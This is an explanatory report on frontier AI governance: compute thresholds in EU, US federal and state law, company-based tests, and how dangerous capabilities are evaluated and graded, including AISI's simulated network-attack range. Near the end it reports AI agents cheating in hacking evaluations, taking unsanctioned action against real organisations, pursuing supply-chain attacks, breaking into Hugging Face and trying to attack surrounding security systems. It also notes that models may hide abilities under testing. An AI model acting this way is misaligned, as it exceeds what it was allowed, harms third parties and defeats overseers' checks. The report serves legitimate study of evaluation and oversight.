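President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its main training threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's. The threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. The order also set a hardware threshold for any cluster in a single data centre that had fast connections between its machines and could theoretically perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. About 101,000 H100s would reach that at 16-bit speed, and Colossus 1, the Memphis site that Anthropic agreed to rent in 2026, holds the equivalent of about 300,000. Of all these measures, the hardware threshold came closest to tracking who holds compute, since a company could cross it without training anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

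SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used a training compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Critics had objected that falling prices would bring more and more developers above a fixed threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how legislators responded by adding a condition that the training compute cost at least $100 million. At half of peak speed, an H100 would take about 56 million hours to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Those hours cost $112 million at $2 an hour and $84 million at $1.50, so a modest fall in rental prices would have exempted a model that the bill covered before the condition was added.

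SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, replaced the cost condition with a test of company size. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a model on a broad data set with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which Davis Polk describes as those that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. According to JD Supra, the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

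New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered developers that spent more than $100 million on compute, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. The amended Act keeps the 10<sup>26</sup> compute threshold but replaces the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. Illinois has followed with SB 315. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes both states' frameworks as inspired by California's.

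| Law | Training-compute line | Other tests | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which a developer can contest | Commission can designate models below the line | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; 10<sup>23</sup> for biological models | Clusters of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Revenue above $500 million for some duties | In force |
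| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

California's law counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer cannot avoid it by training in integer arithmetic. Neither California's law nor the EU's has a compute threshold for biological models like the one in the executive order. Their thresholds apply only to general models, so they do not cover a specialised system for designing toxins, however much compute its developer uses.

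### Attempts to move the lines

The EU has kept its compute threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> despite several calls to change it. The Commission can amend the figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. The EU's July 2026 amendments delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into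 Force*. The consolidated text of that month still has 10<sup>25</sup>, and no report of a later change had appeared by early December.

California's Department of Technology must reassess the definitions every year from 2027. It can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. Pressure to change the definitions will probably grow quickly. JD Supra cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

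### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds because they think training compute is the best available way to identify models that deserve a closer look, but they do not think it can be used to determine what safeguards a model needs.

Capability has generally risen with training compute, so a high enough threshold should cover most potentially dangerous models, along with some harmless ones. Supporters of compute thresholds accept including harmless models because crossing the threshold leads to tests and risk assessments, and a model that passes them need not face the strictest rules.

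Supporters of compute thresholds also argue that a developer can calculate training compute in advance with little effort, and that outsiders can check the figure. The AI Act relies on developers knowing the figure in advance. Pinsent Masons points to the Act's recitals, which expect developers to know before training ends that they will cross the threshold, because a large run takes considerable planning. A high threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford such runs.

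Other measures lack at least one of these advantages. Parameter count doesn't reflect the amount of training data. Capability scores are closer to what regulators care about, but they become available late. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a law triggered by dangerous test results would give developers a reason not to look for such results.

### The case against it

Machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker challenged the link between compute and risk in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that compute is a poor guide to capability across models from different years or with different designs. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that much smaller models soon outperformed, including Meta's Llama 3 8B. By the 6*ND* formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, compared with 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> for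 Llama 3 8B.

She also pointed out that much improvement happens after training and is not included in a count of training compute. Developers can give a finished model tools, let it search documents, or have it reason step by step before answering.

Hooker's most basic objection to compute thresholds is that researchers cannot predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so no single number marks the point where models become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that no research finding singles out 10<sup>26</sup>. That number was a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Hooker concluded that compute thresholds, as governments had designed them, would probably fail to reduce risk. She recommended thresholds that are updated as models change, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

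Supporters and critics of compute thresholds agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but they disagree about which errors matter. A harmless model above the threshold creates extra work for its developer and wastes some of the regulator's time, whereas nobody is required to examine a dangerous model below it. Heim and Koessler's case for thresholds can tolerate many harmless models being caught. It would be much weaker if dangerous models regularly appeared below the threshold, particularly at companies that no regulator was already watching.

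### How the arguments have held up

Training compute thresholds faced their first serious test in September 2024, when OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, and that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

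Reinforcement learning has also made training compute harder to count. When governments first proposed compute thresholds, the standard view was that about 99% of training compute went into pre-training, the long initial run on general data. By mid-2025, outside observers estimated that the later stages used 10 to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a training-compute threshold misses this shift, but their paper defines training compute as what a developer uses before reinforcement learning begins. The EU and California also count the later stages, which answers part of the objection. But a unit of compute may still produce more capability in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, so two models with the same total compute can differ greatly.

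Compute spent on running a model is a bigger problem for the thresholds. A 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning and a hundred times as many to write 100,000. The longer reasoning gives better results on many tasks, but it doesn't change the model's training compute or, therefore, its legal status. A regulator could count the compute used to run the model, but that amount would depend on each customer's budget and would not be known when the developer releases the model.

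Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker OpenAI model. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by applying extra reinforcement learning to a smaller model than by enlarging the initial training run. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and the next generation to use more compute again. The finding is a problem for ranking models by compute, but less so for using a low threshold as a filter. GPT-4 is widely thought to have exceeded the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2023, so GPT-5 could use much less compute than GPT-4.5 and still exceed it. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> is more likely to fall between two such models and cover only the weaker one.

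Better algorithms also let capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold, though more slowly. If developers need three times less compute each year to reach a given capability, one that required 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP will require 10<sup>25</sup> / 3<sup>3</sup>, or about 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, three years later. To keep covering models with that capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold 27-fold. But the European Commission lists a model with only 1.7 billion parameters that also took 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens of data. A threshold that low would therefore cover many small models that lack the capability.

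A regulator who wanted to cover only the most advanced models would have to keep raising the compute threshold, since those models' training compute keeps growing. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests this approach, as do the complaints Bertuzzi reports about tens of models crossing 10<sup>25</sup>. But a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2024 is no safer in 2027 just because better models exist. A single threshold cannot both rise with the most advanced models and stay at the level associated with a dangerous ability, and legislators have generally not said which they want.

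Problems with how to count compute have proved more manageable. Ball and Ramakrishnan listed several, including whether to count synthetic data, which the Commission's guidelines settled eleven days later. Others remain open. The guidelines exclude compute that improves a model only through what humans learn from it, and it is unclear whether this exclusion covers research carried out by an AI system. Distillation is also a gap in America. Lawfare suggests that California may need to count the larger model's compute, because otherwise a developer could train a large model and distil it into a small one that the law does not cover. California's count would then differ from the EU's, and the same model could be above one threshold and below the other even if the two were equal.

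On this evidence, training compute ranks models poorly but identifies the companies that make them fairly well. Any regulator using these thresholds would already have been watching OpenAI, which built o1-mini and GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3 is the harder case because its developer was not an obvious target for regulators. The model was well above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models but probably below the higher thresholds for systemic risk and frontier models.

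### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the legal threshold on the company rather than the model. Their illustrative wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with American financial regulation, where many rules depend on the size of the institution because its products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs are regulated product by product, but a company's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

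Their better argument is that some of the risk does not come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. It might also have one model that is very capable but knows little about biology, and a weaker one that has dangerous biological data, and the two could be more dangerous in combination. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that auditors examine whole organisations for similar reasons. (Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the co-authors, so this is not wholly independent support.)

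Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and recombine their models, so a law that requires a report on each new one has to specify how much change makes a model new. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, a covered company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems.

A company could try to evade a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking and labour law, and that an attempt would be easy to spot with so few frontier developers. This seems right for the well-known American companies, but it is less reassuring for a foreign developer whose accounts a regulator cannot inspect.

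They also expect a company-based threshold to need updating less often than a compute threshold, but recent spending makes this doubtful. A $1 billion threshold for compute spending would have missed Anthropic in 2023, when it was already a frontier developer, and by the third quarter of 2026 the company was spending that much about every ten days. The list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models, but a dollar threshold has to keep up with costs to identify those companies.

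Revenue, which California and New York use, is easier to verify than research spending but less closely related to the risk. A start-up that raised billions from investors but had no sales could train a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and still not count as a large frontier developer. A big company could qualify because of revenue from an unrelated business if it trained a single such model. California reduces this problem by using compute to decide who is a frontier developer, and revenue only to decide which of them have heavier duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a mixed test of this general kind a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps the drawbacks of counting compute.

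Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art in performance, rather than by fixed numbers. This definition adjusts as systems improve, and it would have included DeepSeek-V3. But a company cannot apply it before training, and someone has to measure the state of the art and judge what counts as a year behind it.

Company-based tests work least well when dangerous capabilities spread beyond the largest developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for those developers would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons, and that they have no very good answer to this problem. Lowering the spending threshold would cover many harmless companies and still miss anyone who cheaply modified a capable open model. Of these legal tests, only the EU's power to designate models below 10<sup>25</sup>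 FLOP could cover a small developer's model because of its capabilities, and the Commission would first need evidence of those capabilities.

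## How dangerous capabilities are detected and graded

A compute threshold identifies models that warrant capability evaluations. Evaluators start with a harm they want to prevent and work back to something they can measure in a laboratory. They lose some information at each step, and most disagreements about a model's rating are about one of these steps.

### From a harm to an alarm

Meta's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, has one of the more concrete starting points. The outcomes Meta wants to prevent include an attack in which AI breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. One ability that would make this possible, according to Meta, is completing complex "capture-the-flag" challenges as reliably as a professional. In these challenges, a player exploits a weakness in a computer system to retrieve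 a hidden piece of text. The harm here is a compromised company, the bottleneck is skill at hacking without supervision, and the challenges are a proxy test for that skill.

Of the twelve frameworks in that assessment, only Meta's and xAI's contain concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. xAI's divides the making of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps and identifies the critical ones, so evaluators can see where a model's help would matter most. Nine of the twelve companies track between two and four kinds of risk, and none commits to a process for finding new kinds, which means a harm that nobody has identified will have no test.

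The proxy also has to resemble the harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used capture-the-flag challenges for years but thinks even the hardest ones test skills in isolation. In a real attack, an intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines, which can take human experts days or weeks. By that standard, Meta's proxy is too narrow for Meta's own scenario, because a model could pass every challenge and still fail to complete an attack across a large network.

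Next, evaluators try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, or because it ran out of tokens or had only one attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such limits by testing up to 12 models on seven sets of hard tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, published tests typically allow about 64,000 tokens per question, while the researchers allowed 5 million. They also let a model submit up to 999 answers and summarise its earlier work when it ran short of memory. In half of the runs on the non-hacking tasks, they told the model whether each answer was correct.

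Scores on several task sets, including the hacking tasks, kept rising well beyond the usual token limits, and newer models usually scored higher when allowed many tokens. A test with a small fixed limit may therefore miss more of a model's ability with each generation, making it less useful as an early warning. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods, so a determined attacker might get more out of the same models. They recommend that evaluators report a curve of scores against tokens instead of a single score. The curve helps show what a model could do for people with little money, at the low end, and for well-funded attackers, at the high end.

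The developer then sets an alert threshold far enough below the dangerous level to leave time to respond. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* cites the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a developer that needs three months to build safeguards would have to set the alert at about 64% of the dangerous level (2<sup>−3/4.7</sup>), even if it tested every day. If it tested every three months, the threshold would have to be about 41%, because the capability could grow for another three months before anyone noticed.

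The testing schedule is therefore part of the threshold, but seven of the twelve companies say little or nothing about how often they test. Anthropic's May 2025 policy was the only one to base its testing schedule on both elapsed time and growth in compute. Naver, a South Korean internet company, commits to testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

### The Last Ones: a simulated network attack

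AISI built a test called The Last Ones to measure whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack. It is a "cyber range", a simulated network that experts have filled with machines, services and weaknesses. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

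A model may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI usually gives a leading model ten attempts. AISI records how many steps the model completes on average and how often it finishes. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten attempts cost about $850, less than a security consultant charges for a day.

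| Reported in 2026 | Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps completed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 22 |
| Late April | GPT-5.5 | 2 | not given |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 | not given |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | not given |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 |
| July | The most capable US models | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |

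The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

Ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar scores. If a model succeeds three times in ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview means very little. The order was reversed on AISI's separate hacking tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average scores on expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. AISI's own post in April had put Mythos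 Preview at 73% on expert-level tasks. The two published figures for Mythos Preview therefore differ by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.8 points between the two models in Digital Watch's article.

The rise over the whole series is much better supported, and part of it occurred between two versions of the same model. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range twice as often as the version AISI had tested about a month earlier. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. A developer that tests only when it launches a model with a new name could miss a change this large.

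In July, a model that anyone would soon be able to download also completed the range. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, the first model known to complete the attack, on 7 April. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, just over three months later. A broader comparison that AISI made before testing Kimi K3 had put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months in 2025.

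The lag between closed and open models may be the most useful thing the range measures. If an ability appears first in a model that its developer can monitor and restrict, defenders have time to repair their systems before open models catch up. An alarm based on the closed models would have given them roughly three months.

Simple arithmetic suggests that gradual improvement could have produced the jump from no complete attacks to several. If a model has the same chance *p* of completing each step, independently of the others, its chance of completing all 32 is *p*<sup>32</sup>. That is about 1% when *p* is 87%, 27% when *p* is 96%, and 52% when *p* is 98%. Real steps differ in difficulty, so this is only a sketch, but it explains why the average number of steps completed gives earlier warning than the number of complete attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 already averaged 16 steps when no model had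 ever completed all 32.

The average number of steps completed is an imperfect measure of capability. Kimi K3 averaged only one step more than Opus 4.6, but it finished once and Opus 4.6 never did. AISI also warns that when a model stalls, the step count does not show whether it lacked a particular hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan.

### What a pass or a failure can show

The same test is rarely good at both showing that a danger is present and ruling it out. One complete attack on the cyber range The Last Ones proves that a model can carry out such an attack. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to them. AISI does not claim that the model could defeat a well-defended network, because the range has no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms.

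Attackers can also retry, so low success rates are less reassuring than they look. A model that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries. On a real network, however, early failures might alert defenders and end the attack, and the range does not measure this.

Failures are harder to interpret, and they don't prove that a model is safe. When the first version of Mythos Preview did not complete the Cooling Tower range in April, AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came before the equipment. Within about a month, the newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

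To rule out a danger, evaluators need a test that is easier than causing the harm, and they need to try hard to get the model to pass it. If a model cannot find a known flaw in a small program when it has ample tokens, tools and hints, it will not find unknown flaws in a bank's network. Such tests work well for weak models, but strong models pass them, and a pass shows only that the danger has not been ruled out. A model may also hide what it can do if it recognises that it is being tested, which makes a low score weaker evidence that it lacks the capability.

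A reassuring test result can also stop being valid after release if users can modify the model. On 26 October 2026, AISI reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models was effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. A test of the model as released would show the filter's benefit but miss any capabilities that fine-tuning could restore. The evaluator has to fine-tune the model as an attacker would, or limit the conclusion to people who lack the skill to do so.

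### Precursory capabilities and key risk indicators

If a dangerous ability is hard to test for, evaluators can look for the abilities it depends on. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, calls these precursory capabilities. Its paper *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) defines them as "but for" skills, without which a model could not perform the harmful action, and arranges them in zones from basic skills to those closest to an unacceptable risk. Apollo wants developers to tell government institutes about a precursory capability as soon as they find one, before release, and wants the institutes to alert one another.

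Its example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The idea is easier to follow on AISI's range, where the attack chain is already divided into milestones. A model must explore the network before it can reach the later machines, and each milestone brings it closer to a full takeover. A warning system triggered only by a full takeover would have given no signal before April 2026.

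The approach depends on finding skills that are necessary for the dangerous capability. A model might reach the same end by another route, and its lack of a listed skill would then be falsely reassuring. Many early precursors are also useful for ordinary work. Almost every capable model can write code and plan a long task, so alerts on those skills would go off constantly. The zones are most informative near the dangerous end, where they leave the least time to act. Apollo proposes that the industry agree on a common list through standards bodies, starting with work by the Frontier Model Forum.

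Key risk indicators are measurable stand-ins for the level of risk, such as the share of attack steps a model completes. They make it possible to hold a company accountable for a model's dangerous skills. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, examines how far companies have gone towards this. It scores the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, which the researchers derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion scores zero if the framework doesn't mention it and 100% if the framework meets it to the highest standard. One or two researchers set the initial scores, and two others reviewed them.

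The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere, a Canadian company that develops AI models for businesses, scored 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a little under half of the typical company's shortfall comes from not doing things that at least one competitor already does.

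Numerical thresholds were among the weakest points. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for them, relying on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without stating how much help to an attacker is meaningful. OpenAI, one of the exceptions, set its threshold for AI that improves itself at a generational improvement in models in one-fifth of the time comparable progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. This can be checked in principle, although somebody has to decide what counts as a generation. Companies gave even fewer numbers for safeguards than for risks. None scored above 10% for measurable limits such as a maximum rate at which users get round a model's refusals.

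These scores measure what companies have written down. A company with good private procedures and a brief public document would score badly, and one with detailed thresholds set far too high could score well. The researchers acknowledge both problems, and that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. They graded Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. Still, the finding about numerical thresholds requires little judgement, because a reader can check whether a document contains one.

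Developers can train towards a published numerical threshold, and a test may become too easy within months. But if the threshold isn't numerical, outsiders cannot tell how close a model is to crossing it, and the developer can decide what counts as crossing it after seeing the result.

### The grades at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI grades each risk it tracks as High or Critical. A model qualifies as Critical for hacking if, without human help, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (which use flaws unknown to the software's maker) of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the first model it has rated Critical in any form of hacking ability.

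Anthropic's 2025 policy used numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which attach a set of protections to each level of danger. ASL-3 protections, for example, should make it highly unlikely that an attacker with realistic resources could consistently get help from a model in ways that greatly increase the attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. SaferAI's researchers noted that Anthropic had not yet defined the equivalent requirements for ASL-4. Anthropic now has a separate threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold, although it said the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

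The Google DeepMind framework that SaferAI assessed sets a single Critical Capability Level for most risks, and more than one only for "instrumental reasoning", which concerns a model's ability to work around human control. It is the only one of the twelve frameworks that covers hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also links its capability levels to published standards of security against theft, which SaferAI rated more highly than Anthropic's or OpenAI's equivalents. But it describes the levels as posing a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of that phrase.

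Nobody can convert one company's grade into another's. OpenAI's scale has an intermediate level, and Google DeepMind's mostly does not, so a model that OpenAI would rate High might have no rating at Google DeepMind. The grades also do not predict what a company will do with a model. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because of its hacking skill, while OpenAI released Astra at its highest rating with restrictions on the most advanced hacking functions. For comparing developers, a shared outside test such as AISI's range is much more informative than the companies' grades.

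### How much warning did "High" give?

OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026 and first rated one Critical on 1 September. If High is an early-warning level, the warning came about seven months before the Critical rating.

That figure makes the rating look more useful than it was. Every leading OpenAI model in between stayed at High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. Because the rating did not change as the models improved, it was close to useless as a forecast. Nobody could have told from it whether Critical was two months or two years away. OpenAI did strengthen its protections with each launch after February, and to that extent the High level worked as a trigger for safeguards.

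OpenAI gave a more specific warning on 7 August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests over the previous few days meant it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The confirmation came 25 days later and the release two days after that, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The warning gave OpenAI a few weeks to prepare for releasing Astra but no time to prepare for having it, because the model already existed and could do most of what worried the company.

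The change from "cannot rule out" to "meets" also shows how the evidence for each claim differs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence the company had by September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model turns known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI then worked with human experts to test Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the computer, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

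This is strong evidence that Astra can attack some hardened systems. But the definition requires "many" systems and exploits "of all severity levels", and the published examples cover only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI used its judgement for the rest and erred on the side of caution. Further evidence comes from Irregular, an outside security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

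Scores on a test like Irregular's could provide a better warning. OpenAI's definition of Critical includes no such score. Had OpenAI published one, outsiders could have tracked how close each model came to it and estimated the time remaining. AISI's range did provide a public series of results during those months. Completing an attack on an undefended network falls short of OpenAI's definition, but anyone who followed those results in April and May had better grounds to expect a Critical rating than someone who knew only the "High" rating.

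### When the test runs out

Time horizons are an attempt to provide a scale that keeps working as models improve. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without supervision, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. To calculate it, researchers time people on many tasks, run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve:

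*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*a* − *b* log<sub>2</sub> *t*)</sup>)

*P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time, and the fit determines *a* and *b*. The chance is 50% when log<sub>2</sub> *t* = *a*/*b*. The horizon for 80% success is the 50% horizon multiplied by 2<sup>−ln 4/*b*</sup>, so if *b* is 0.69, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

AISI reads METR's results as showing that the 80% horizon for software tasks, meaning the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos Preview is included. For hacking tasks, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the 80% horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did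 much better than either trend implied.

By then the measure was failing, because the fit needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the curve has no downward slope from which to estimate the horizon. The longest task in AISI's suite takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and says the horizons would be impossible to calculate without this limit. So the trend that looks most like a forecast comes from a test that holds the strongest models back. The results are still useful for comparing models over time, but they are misleading as a measure of what an attacker could do.

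METR's software tasks are also too easy to measure the most capable models precisely. In May 2026, METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours. It did not consider its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust either. A test at its ceiling can still show that a model is very capable, but it can no longer show how fast models are improving, which is the most important information for an early-warning system. AISI is building harder cyber ranges with active defenders, and it will need to finish them faster than models master the existing ones.

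### Test scores and real harm

Harm also depends on people, prices and defences, but ten of the twelve companies SaferAI rated scored 10% or less for monitoring these outside conditions. Prices alone can change the risk a good deal. AISI calculated that a full-length run on its range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models did not get as far, but if a model as capable as Opus 4.6 became available at DeepSeek's price, an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the current cost of one, without any change in capability scores.

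AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that finds the answer by breaking the test has not shown the skill being tested, though it may have shown another dangerous one, so its score is ambiguous. More realistic tests also carry risks. During one of AISI's routine hacking evaluations, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. A follow-up on 23 October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that others rely on. Evaluators can isolate their tests more strictly, but this makes the test network less realistic.

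Two well-designed tests of a model's inclinations can give conflicting results. In July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then built tests that offered a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of them and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. On 28 September, AISI published simulations in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be right, because the tests offered different opportunities for misbehaviour. OpenAI had modelled its tests on the July break-in, so a good result was poor evidence about other kinds of incident.

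Biology has the widest gap between test results and harm, because a model can answer questions about laboratory work but a person has to do it. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of constructing a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, while the other had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (about 6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

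These models had scored well on written biology tests, so the trial is good evidence that such scores overstate what a beginner can achieve in the lab. It is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because only nine people finished in total and the researchers would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The result is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who have the manual skills the novices lacked, and about the models of late 2026. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with those models.

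## Where to set the alarm, and how to combine indicators

Every test of a dangerous capability is sometimes wrong. A lower alarm level misses fewer dangerous models but flags more harmless ones.

Suppose that evaluators test 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average, the results look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
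|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (5) | 4 | 1 |
| Harmless (95) | 9.5 | 85.5 |

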